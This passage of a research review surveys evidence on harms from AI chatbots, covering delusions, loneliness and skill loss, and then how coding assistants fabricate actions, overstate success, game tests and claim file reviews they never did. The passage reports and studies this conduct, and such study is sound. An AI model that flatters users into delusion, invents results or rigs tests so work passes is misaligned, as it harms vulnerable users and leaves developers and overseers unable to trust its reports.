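The Human Line Project also collected reports through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports received between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. Most of the research team works at King's College London, but Brisson is a co-author. After the team discarded empty, duplicate and very thin responses, 185 accounts remained, 95 from people who said a chatbot had harmed them and 90 from relatives, partners and friends of such people. Pairs of clinicians read each account and noted what it clearly described.

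The clinicians found delusions in 102 of the accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. The clinicians agreed only moderately about which accounts described delusions, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be because a short account written months later rarely shows how firmly somebody believed something.

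The two groups of reporters described very different experiences.

| Feature | Accounts by the person harmed | Accounts by someone close to them |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |

People in the middle of a delusion usually lack insight, the psychiatric term for awareness that one's beliefs or experiences may be symptoms of illness. A man who thinks a chatbot has revealed his genius to him is likely to recommend it. He can report the harm only after he begins to doubt the belief, which may be months later or never, and meanwhile he may drop the friends who would have noticed. Even an easy-to-find complaints button will therefore catch very few of these cases while they are happening.

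The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The two sets of accounts describe different people, and relatives may mostly write about severe cases. The form for relatives also included direct questions about whether the person had isolated themselves and whether they had said the AI was alive, which could inflate those two figures. It had no question about insight, so its wording is less likely to explain the gap there.

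Among the people who reported their own harm, 55% had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The form for relatives had no question about diagnoses, so the 32% figure for the whole sample is almost certainly too low. Everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm to a group that campaigns about it, so Morrin and colleagues treat the data as an early signal and draw no conclusions about how common the harm is or whether chatbots cause it.

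Only 86 accounts said when the trouble started, and most put it between April and September 2025. That timing fits both the April update and a feature added that month that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, but more people were also using chatbots by then. The group stopped gathering reports in early February 2026, and symptoms had lasted a median of four months in the accounts that gave a duration. Many people who became ill around the end of 2025 would therefore not yet have been well enough to write in, or their families would not yet have connected the illness with a chatbot. This delay could explain some of the fall in reported cases after September.

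### Hospital records

Medical records can reveal harm from chatbots without patients having to volunteer for a survey about AI. Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and posted early results in November 2025. The search found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, according to Futurism, and Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use appeared to have harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening delusions. Østergaard called this the tip of the iceberg. He also said that such notes had become more common partly because staff were more aware of the technology.

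The largest search so far came from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there checked the records after noticing more patients arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, JAMA Psychiatry, October 2026) covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The team searched the notes for AI-related words, kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes by hand.

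They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, or 0.013% of everyone treated. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to find recipes. Of the 28 with harmful use, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, against 18% of those who had used chatbots harmlessly. A first episode of psychosis is not necessarily a first mental illness. Sixteen of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication.

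Medical records undercount this harm. A search finds a case only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor learns about the chatbot, and someone records it in words the search includes. The Vanderbilt search also left out anyone without a psychotic diagnosis, even if they had become dependent or suicidal. Fewer than a third of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed mention seeing a health professional.

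Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues point out that this coincides with the model's known sycophancy, but add that their study design cannot establish cause. Because 23 of the 40 months in the study came after the release, about 16 cases would have fallen in that period if they had arrived at a steady rate. Growth in chatbot use, and in doctors' awareness of it, could account for much of the difference. The notes mention ChatGPT in only 15 cases and do not show which model the patient was using.

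Some psychiatrists think the alarm is greater than the evidence supports. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that he expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came. The Vanderbilt figures are consistent with his experience, since 28 cases in 40 months is about one every six weeks in a very large centre. Torous also warned that press reports may omit a family history of schizophrenia. Even when a chatbot seems to have triggered the psychosis, he said, people have often been staying up all night and isolating themselves, which is bad for anyone's mental health.

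Delusions have also long involved the technology of the day. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* notes that patients in earlier decades believed the radio or television was sending them messages. Few psychiatrists concluded from this that broadcasting causes psychosis. Torous accepts that chatbots differ in one respect, since a psychiatrist can truthfully tell a patient that the television isn't talking to him but can't say the same about a chatbot.

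Torous and two colleagues classify cases by the chatbot's role. A catalyst sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it, an amplifier worsens an existing illness, and a co-author develops a harmful story with the user over time. The chatbot may also be only the object of the delusion, in which case taking it away would probably change little. Bergson and colleagues applied this scheme to their 28 patients. The chatbot was an amplifier in 18 cases, the object in six and a catalyst in three, and one patient fitted none of the categories.

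The sceptics are probably right that a chatbot rarely makes a healthy person psychotic. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes the best candidate for such a case, a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. After eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. The chatbot consistently supported these beliefs, but nobody can know whether he would have become ill that spring without it.

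The distinction between causing a mental illness and worsening one matters less to a provider than to a psychiatrist, because worsening an illness is also a harm and people with mental illness are among the product's ordinary users. Even a rare harm can affect many people. If a product has 900 million weekly users, a harm to one in 100,000 of them affects 9,000 people.

### What the conversations contained

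Doctors' notes and survey answers describe the conversations second-hand. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations directly, using 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public call for volunteers, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists had already corroborated some of their stories. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had a language model label every message. In a sample they checked, the labels matched their own judgement 78% of the time.

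More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, a chatbot gave the user or his ideas grand importance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in return within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as otherwise. Romance may have kept people talking, or the most attached people may have both declared their love and stayed longer.

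The logs also contained 69 messages in which users disclosed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. They discouraged violence in response to only 17% of the 82 messages about violence towards others. The paper gives the share of these cases in which they encouraged violence as a third in two places and as 17% in another, but the 17% may be a mix-up with the share in which they discouraged it.

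Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion, so every log they kept had some. They also had no comparison logs from contented users. A chatbot that praises everybody's ideas would produce much the same sycophancy figures in harmless conversations, so the study cannot distinguish harmful flattery from harmless flattery. Its main contribution is to show that chatbots did reinforce these users' beliefs, message after message. Earlier evidence of this consisted of screenshots and recollections.

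### Delusions and dependence on the four scales

| Property | Delusions | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Months in 2025, and years from the earliest known case | Months or longer, until a provider withdraws the model |
| Visibility | Weeks for a relative, months or never for the user | Hidden until the user loses the chatbot |
| Attributability | Days to identify the chatbot if someone has the logs, but often impossible to identify the version or prove the cause | Easy to link grief to a withdrawal, hard to show what created the attachment |
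| Reversibility | Months to change the model, and months, years or never for the person | Weeks to restore a model, unknown for the person |

The detection delay was about five months, counted from the Utah complaint to OpenAI's concession in August, but the harm is older. Four of the Vanderbilt cases predate GPT-4o. Torous recounted that in 2021 a British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, and that court records later showed a chatbot had encouraged him. At that time nobody was looking for a pattern in such cases. A provider could shorten the delay by searching its users' conversations, as OpenAI had begun to do by October 2025, though this would reduce their privacy somewhat.

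The chatbot involved is usually easy to identify because the conversations are on the user's phone, but the model version is harder to establish. Even with complete logs, Moore and colleagues could not determine which model nine of their 19 participants had been using. Where they could identify the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. The GPT-5 chats still contained sycophancy and delusions, but they had too little data to compare the two models, so they could not tell from the logs whether GPT-5 had reduced these problems much.

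Recovery varied widely. The young man with the theory about tariffs had no symptoms seven months after leaving hospital and was working full-time. Of the 185 accounts from the support group, eight mention recovery and 30 describe continuing symptoms, while most mention neither. Four relatives and friends wrote about a suicide. Others who wrote in described 17 lost homes, 11 divorces and five parents who had lost custody of a child.

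## Slow effects that no single user would report

Unlike delusions, which eventually alarm somebody, or grief over a withdrawn model, which users express within days, some effects of chatbots build up without any event that a user would report. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT how to word a complaint to his landlord, when a year earlier he would have rung his brother. The letter is good and he saves twenty minutes. If he does the same with his next hundred questions, he may end up speaking to his brother less and writing worse letters on his own, but he has no incident to report because nothing went wrong on any particular day.

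A user may like the way a chatbot gradually changes him. Even if he feels lonelier after a year, so do many people who never use a chatbot, so neither he nor his doctor has a reason to suspect it. The number of people harmed before an alarm is *k*/*q*, and the reporting share *q* is close to zero here, so reports will almost never raise the alarm. The effect shows up only when someone compares users with similar people who don't use a chatbot, and there are fewer and fewer of those people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that a third of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year.

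### Experiments on flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models about 3,000 requests for advice, and the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a quarrel. Readers had blamed the writer in all of the chosen posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

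Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, the people whose chatbot endorsed their conduct rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were more likely to say they would use it again.

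The experiment lasted one conversation and measured people's intentions straight afterwards. The comparison chatbot criticised people, so part of the gap may come from criticism making them more contrite. The experiment had no neutral chatbot because people often read neutral answers as mild approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a small difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people as before but felt almost as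 well understood by the chatbot as by their friends and family. Someone affected this way would probably complain about his friends rather than report the chatbot. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

A company that tests a new chatbot personality for only a few days can also overestimate how much users will like it. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of an open-weight model, ranging from cold to very warm, and had their British adults talk to one of them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. People with a warm version were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the month of chatting did not measurably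 improve their mental or social health.

### Experiments on loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the first large trial of chatbot use and loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free topics. The paper's first version, in March 2025, reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users. The revised version found no significant effect from any assigned condition.

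The remaining finding was that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, whatever their assigned condition. This is a correlation, and loneliness may have driven the use, because the trial did not randomise how much time people spent with the chatbot. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether having one makes people lonelier.

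Two trials from 2026 did include people who used AI less. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a Fortune article, that the trial had 12,365 participants and that people found the conversations pleasant. A provider that asked only about the conversations would therefore have missed the harm.

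*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. One group abstained for 14 days and the other for one day, while software on their computers blocked more than thirty AI assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

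Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the ban they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. The ban had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Participants knew which group they were in, and only 442 of the 625 answered the last survey, so the lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one.

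The French and American trials support each other, because adding AI conversations made people lonelier and removing AI made them less lonely. But the effects vary between people. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. People who live alone may have less company for a chatbot to displace. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that, among 296 first-year students, two weeks with a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

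### Loss of skill

A person who loses a skill to AI may still do better work than before while the tool is available. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but afterwards they did worse without it and gave up more often. The trials show that reliance can develop quickly, but not that anyone permanently lost an established skill.

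There is less evidence over longer periods. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI while their expertise gradually eroded. It also cites early evidence that carefully designed AI can help people learn. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that one-time surveys linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking cannot establish a decline, because people with weaker skills may simply use AI more. Measuring a loss of skill requires testing people without AI, but a provider's logs contain only the work people do with it.

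### What providers can see in conversations

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic searched a random sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could weaken users' judgement. They counted a conversation as risky if it could leave the user with false beliefs, if the user handed moral judgements to the chatbot, or if the chatbot took over personal decisions and messages. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Software grouped and summarised these conversations so that the researchers did not have to read private chats.

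The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. About 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice or words. Problems graded moderate or severe appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

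The grades are rough. The larger model's grade was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" conversation that the model graded "severe" would count as a match. As with OpenAI's estimates of users in distress, a few such errors can distort the estimated rate of something so rare.

The method also reveals little about what happens to users later, because it examines each conversation separately and cannot follow one user over several months. It detects regret only if the user expresses it in the same conversation, and someone who sends a harsh message and loses a friend may never mention it to the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their rates of actual harm as lower bounds. Their definition also leaves out most loss of skill, because they count it only when people need the skill to see the world accurately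 or act on their values.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that OpenAI researchers examined about 3 million voice conversations by 6,000 heavy users over three months and also surveyed users. A survey can cover friends and sleep, but studying only heavy users cannot show how they would have fared without the chatbot.

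### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose that 10% of people are severely lonely and that using a chatbot raises the share to 11%. An experiment compares two groups of *n* people, one with the chatbot and one without. By chance alone, the difference between the two measured shares varies with a standard deviation of about √(2*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), where *p* is the base rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the rise must be about 2.8 times that standard deviation. Solving for *n* gives

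*n* ≈ 16*p*(1−*p*)/δ²

With *p* = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, each group needs 16 × 0.09/0.0001 = 14,400 people. The experimenters would expect 1,440 severely lonely people in one group and 1,584 in the other. Detecting half that rise takes 57,600 people per group, because halving δ quadruples the required number.

If loneliness follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations, the size Zhao and colleagues found, would raise the share of people above a fixed cutoff from 10% to about 12%. Their participants were regular users, so the effect on an average user may well be smaller, and a one-percentage-point rise is a plausible target.

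Small academic teams can detect such shifts only by measuring the same people repeatedly. A single survey would need about 1,600 people per group to detect a shift of 0.10 standard deviations. If people's first and second scores correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first score cuts the number to about 580. Zhao and colleagues had just over 300 people per group but surveyed them five times during the trial.

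A large provider has enough users for two groups of 57,600, though it would face other difficulties. Together, the groups would be about one in 7,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025.

One difficulty is finding a comparison group that doesn't use AI. A provider can withhold its own chatbot from some people, but they can use a rival's. If 30% of them do, and the rival's chatbot has the same effect, the measured difference between the groups shrinks by 30% and the experiment needs about twice as many people to detect it. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by paying people and blocking the rival chatbots, which a provider could do only with volunteers.

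Following people up is also difficult. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached only 439 of them, or 37%, about a year later. A provider could invite more people to make up the numbers, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose that 37% of people answer, except among severely lonely chatbot users, of whom only 33% do. If the chatbot raises the share of people who are severely lonely from 10% to 11%, the survey will measure 10% in the group without the chatbot and 9.9% in the group with it. It will miss the rise, and a larger sample would make the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

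The last difficulty is that providers may not want to measure these effects. They already run controlled trials on their users, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 update, and asking the same people a month later about their friends and their mood would cost little. But the answers could count against a feature that brings users back, and lawyers could cite them in court. Companies are not always unwilling, since OpenAI took part in the MIT trial and published a result that was awkward for it. Such studies also need informed consent, because few people expect a software update to be part of an experiment on loneliness.

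### Holdouts, staggered rollouts and panels

Providers could choose among three designs.

| Design | Who is compared | Slow effects it could catch in time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | Users with a new version or feature, and a random few who keep the old one | Loneliness, dependence and changed advice-seeking, within weeks or months | Both groups still have a chatbot |
| Staggered rollout | People or firms that get a tool early, and those that get it later | Loss of skill at work, within the months before everyone has the tool | The comparison ends when the rollout does |
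| Follow-up panel | The same people over several years | Changes in friendships, careers or schooling, in time for later users | Nobody controls who uses AI |

In a random holdout, the provider keeps a small, random share of users on the old version for some months, then surveys users of both versions. This works well for changes in a model's manner, such as a warmer personality or a memory of earlier chats. Trials by Ibrahim, Kirk and their colleagues revealed a difference within three or four weeks, early enough for a provider to adjust the personality. A year-long holdout is harder to run because providers update their models so often that few people would still be using the version being studied by the end.

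A staggered rollout gives everyone the tool eventually, but in a random order. This suits employers, who often introduce software one office at a time anyway. One registered trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, combines a rollout to law firms with laboratory tasks that junior and expert lawyers do twice, three months apart, both with and without AI. Raters score the results without knowing which drafts were written with AI. The unaided tasks matter most because they would show a lawyer's skill declining while the firm's output improved. Randomising whole firms requires more people than randomising individuals, since colleagues resemble one another. In firms of 50 lawyers, even a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' scores more than triples the number of lawyers needed.

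A panel study can follow people for years, but its results are harder to interpret. Among the people Zhang and colleagues reached again, those who had stayed closely involved with Character.AI spent less time with others and reported lower well-being. The chatbot may have caused this, but unhappy people may equally have stayed with it because they had little company. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, as measured by one question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict disconnection.

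Slow effects on children may have to be studied with a panel survey, because no provider could ethically assign twelve-year-olds to several years with or without a chatbot. The survey would have to start before most of them had an account. If it found weaker friendships among chatbot users at sixteen, the provider could change the product for younger children, but the first group would already have grown up with it.

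## Whether users notice when coding assistants fabricate work or game tests

A coding assistant's software logs almost everything the assistant does, whereas the slow effects of chatbots leave no record that connects an injury to a conversation. When a developer asks the assistant to fix a bug, the log shows each file it opened, each command it ran and each result. The assistant then writes a work report, a short account of what it did and whether the fix worked. A report is unfaithful if it contains a false or unsupported claim about what the assistant did or achieved. The developer could often disprove such a claim by reading the log, but the report is meant to make that reading unnecessary.

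### Fabricated actions, overstated success and gamed tests

A fabricated action is one the assistant reports but never took. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research lab Transluce, describes an assistant that was supposed to interview a developer about a planned feature. Its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The assistant made up the developer's choices, saved them as decisions for later work and presented a summary. The developer, confused, asked where the answers had come from.

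Overstated success is more common, and it usually accompanies real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that had to update a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it joins the main code. The assistant combined the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong place and the pull request had not changed.

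Test gaming means getting tests to pass without delivering what the tests are meant to check. The crude way is to weaken the check, as an assistant did in one of Transluce's sessions when it switched off error checking by adding a line to the files in two directories. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) report a less obvious way. They asked two assistants to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, and in 12 of 18 runs the assistants could check their work against 222 tests. The tests had to run on a demonstration page that used the library. In seven of the 12 runs, the assistants wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into that page and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. All seven passed at least 221 tests, and one of them contained no library.

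Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, because the tests were fair and the assistants never saw the tests' code. Without access to the tests, the assistants built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. The experiment covers a single task, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is.

### How often reports are false

Yang and colleagues randomly picked 500 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a collection of about 6,000 coding sessions from open-source developers. They took one report from each session where they could, and compared the claims in 435 reports with the logs. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. Some of these claims were minor. For example, one assistant reported that a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to click a button to load more.

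The study also examined 339 claims that a developer had challenged and the assistant had then withdrawn or corrected. Of these, 69% overstated success. The rest mostly misreported a result, gave a faulty technical explanation or credited work to the wrong file or version. Settling a challenge took an average of 4.3 further user turns and about 13 minutes of recorded time, with medians of three turns and under six minutes. The recorded time excludes the developer's reading and typing, so it misses most of the human effort.

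A second AI can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report, the log behind it and a checklist based on the disputed claims. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was only asked to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. These figures imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in the test, or one in five, were unfaithful. The model missed about 63 of them with the checklist and about 195 without it. Neither count includes unfaithful claims that the human annotators missed.

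*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used much more data, 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, but counted only problems that developers objected to. A language model found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.6% of them the assistant had misreported its own work. That figure is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often reports are false, and it omits cases where a developer believed a false report or fixed the code without objecting. Over the period, developers objected less often per message, but a growing share of their objections concerned false reports.

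Transluce used a language model to judge whole sessions and found some overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. A severe case had to have serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or involve flagrant conduct, such as inventing test results. The judge also needed strong evidence in the transcript, so a case whose consequences appeared only later would not count. In 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff, the rates were 5.7% and 0.1%. The two groups used assistants for different work, so the gap doesn't show that either group was more careful.

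| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with any unfaithful claim | Sampled reports | 37.2% |
| Transluce | Sessions with any overselling | Sampled sessions | 34.7% |
| Transluce | Sessions with severe overselling | Sampled sessions | 1.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of false self-reporting | Episodes a developer objected to | 22.6% |

The top two rates are similar, but one is per session and the other is per report. A session can contain many reports, so it should be more likely than a single report to contain a false claim. Transluce's per-session rate is no higher, probably because its judge ignored claims that would not mislead a reasonable user. The rate of severe overselling is far lower because only about one overselling session in 19 met the stricter standard for severity. Tang and colleagues' figure has a different denominator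 because it leaves out every false report that nobody disputed.

### The share of false claims that users catch

None of these studies measures what share of false claims users notice, and no other study appears to have measured it directly. Without that number, a provider that gets few complaints can't tell whether its assistant rarely makes false claims or its users rarely notice them.

The published figures can't be combined into a reliable estimate of how many false reports users catch, because the answer depends almost entirely on the number of reports per session, which neither study gives. Tang and colleagues' 22.6% comes to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37 of every 100 reports. If a typical session contains one report, these figures suggest that users catch about half of false reports. If it contains four, 100 sessions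 contain about 148 unfaithful reports, and the same 18 objections amount to only 12%.

The two counts also cover different sets of sessions and are based on different definitions of a false claim. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of the false-reporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had identified, but could use only 297, partly because they needed both the original report and an admission from the assistant.

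To estimate how often users notice unfaithful reports, researchers need to count both the noticed reports and the total from the same set. They could start with the 162 reports that Yang and colleagues found to be unfaithful and check what each developer did next. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* data already marks whether the developer's next message pushed back. With 162 reports, the estimate would be accurate to within about eight percentage points.

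Someone would still have to read the objections, because users in SWE-chat push back in 44% of all turns, and many false reports would be followed by an objection to something else. Developers who notice a false claim but silently correct the code would look as if they had missed it. Comparing the assistant's code with what the developer finally saved would reveal some of these corrections, and interviews could reveal others. The researchers would also have to follow the project for weeks, because some faults appear only when somebody uses the feature.

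Another approach is to plant a known number of errors and count how many people find. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial of scientific peer review in which 203 reviewers caught an average of about three of ten major errors, and 68% missed that the conclusions did not follow from the results. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tests AI auditors in a similar way, giving them 50 claims from an AI-written research report, 25 of them corrupted. A version for coding assistants would give developers finished work along with reports that contain false claims. It would probably overestimate how often developers notice false claims in everyday work, since people who know they are being tested look harder.

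An average detection rate would hide large differences between users. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites surveys in which less experienced developers report the largest productivity gains from coding assistants and also struggle most to review the assistants' work. The users who rely most on an assistant's reports may therefore be the least able to check them.

### How false claims come to light

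Users probably notice fabrication or test gaming most often because the software doesn't work. One assistant in Yang and colleagues' study reported that it had fixed a missing database table, but the developer restarted the server and saw the same errors. The assistant's new code had been discarding every instruction to create the tables.

Continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each change on separate machines, catches other cases. After an assistant reported fixing a Windows build, and then tried further repairs, the developer wrote that the build was "still failing in CI". Sometimes a person notices the problem by looking at the result, as when the developer whose assistant had reported "Done" saw that the pull request still showed conflicts.

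Assistants seldom correct themselves before a user objects. Tang and colleagues could see how about a tenth of episodes ended. In those 1,504 episodes, which were of all kinds, the assistant fixed the problem unprompted in 3% and only after an objection in 91%. Admissions of failure seem more dependable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which AI agents build other agents, the agents claimed completion in all nine final reports that were unsupported. None of the 21 reports in which they admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs.

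False claims can stay hidden for a long time when they concern conditions that rarely occur. One assistant in Yang and colleagues' study had to ensure that certain database indexes, which speed up searches, existed in every kind of table. Two tests passed and it reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped tables that already had a particular kind of key. Searches of those tables would have been slower, with no error message. Unhandled conditions made up 21% of the disputed claims, and probably a larger share of the undisputed ones.

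A review that misses something doesn't cause an error message either. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit, and planted defects in some of the files. In 68% of 1,140 runs the assistant left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening it. In 80% of those runs it either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. Assistants that falsely claimed a full review missed the planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that opened every file. A developer can't tell from such a review which problems are missing.

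Weak tests can hide faults as well. Programmers often test code with mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database or a payment service. If a mock behaves differently from the real component, the test can pass even though the software fails. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million code changes from 2025. Coding assistants added mocks in 36% of their changes to tests, compared with 26% for other changes to tests. Mocks are a normal tool, and the study did not check whether these tests were too weak. But a developer who sees a list of passing tests can't tell from it how many used the real component.

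### What an assistant's own passing tests prove

Developers often accept a report because the assistant says its tests passed. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable this evidence is. In the study, 10 assistants, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built 73 software features in stages, each extending the assistant's own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the assistants never saw the results.

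The assistants finished 74% of stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest assistant, passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of stages when its own last test had passed and 68.1% when it had failed. A passing self-test was therefore almost no evidence that the work was correct. When the previous stage had failed, only about a quarter of the stages with passing self-tests were correct.

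An assistant that misunderstands a task can write a test that repeats the mistake and therefore passes. Some of the gap could also come from hidden tests that demanded things nobody had asked for. Wang and colleagues checked 60 stages in which the assistant's tests covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed. In 46, the written specifications stated or implied the behaviour that the assistant got wrong, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code.

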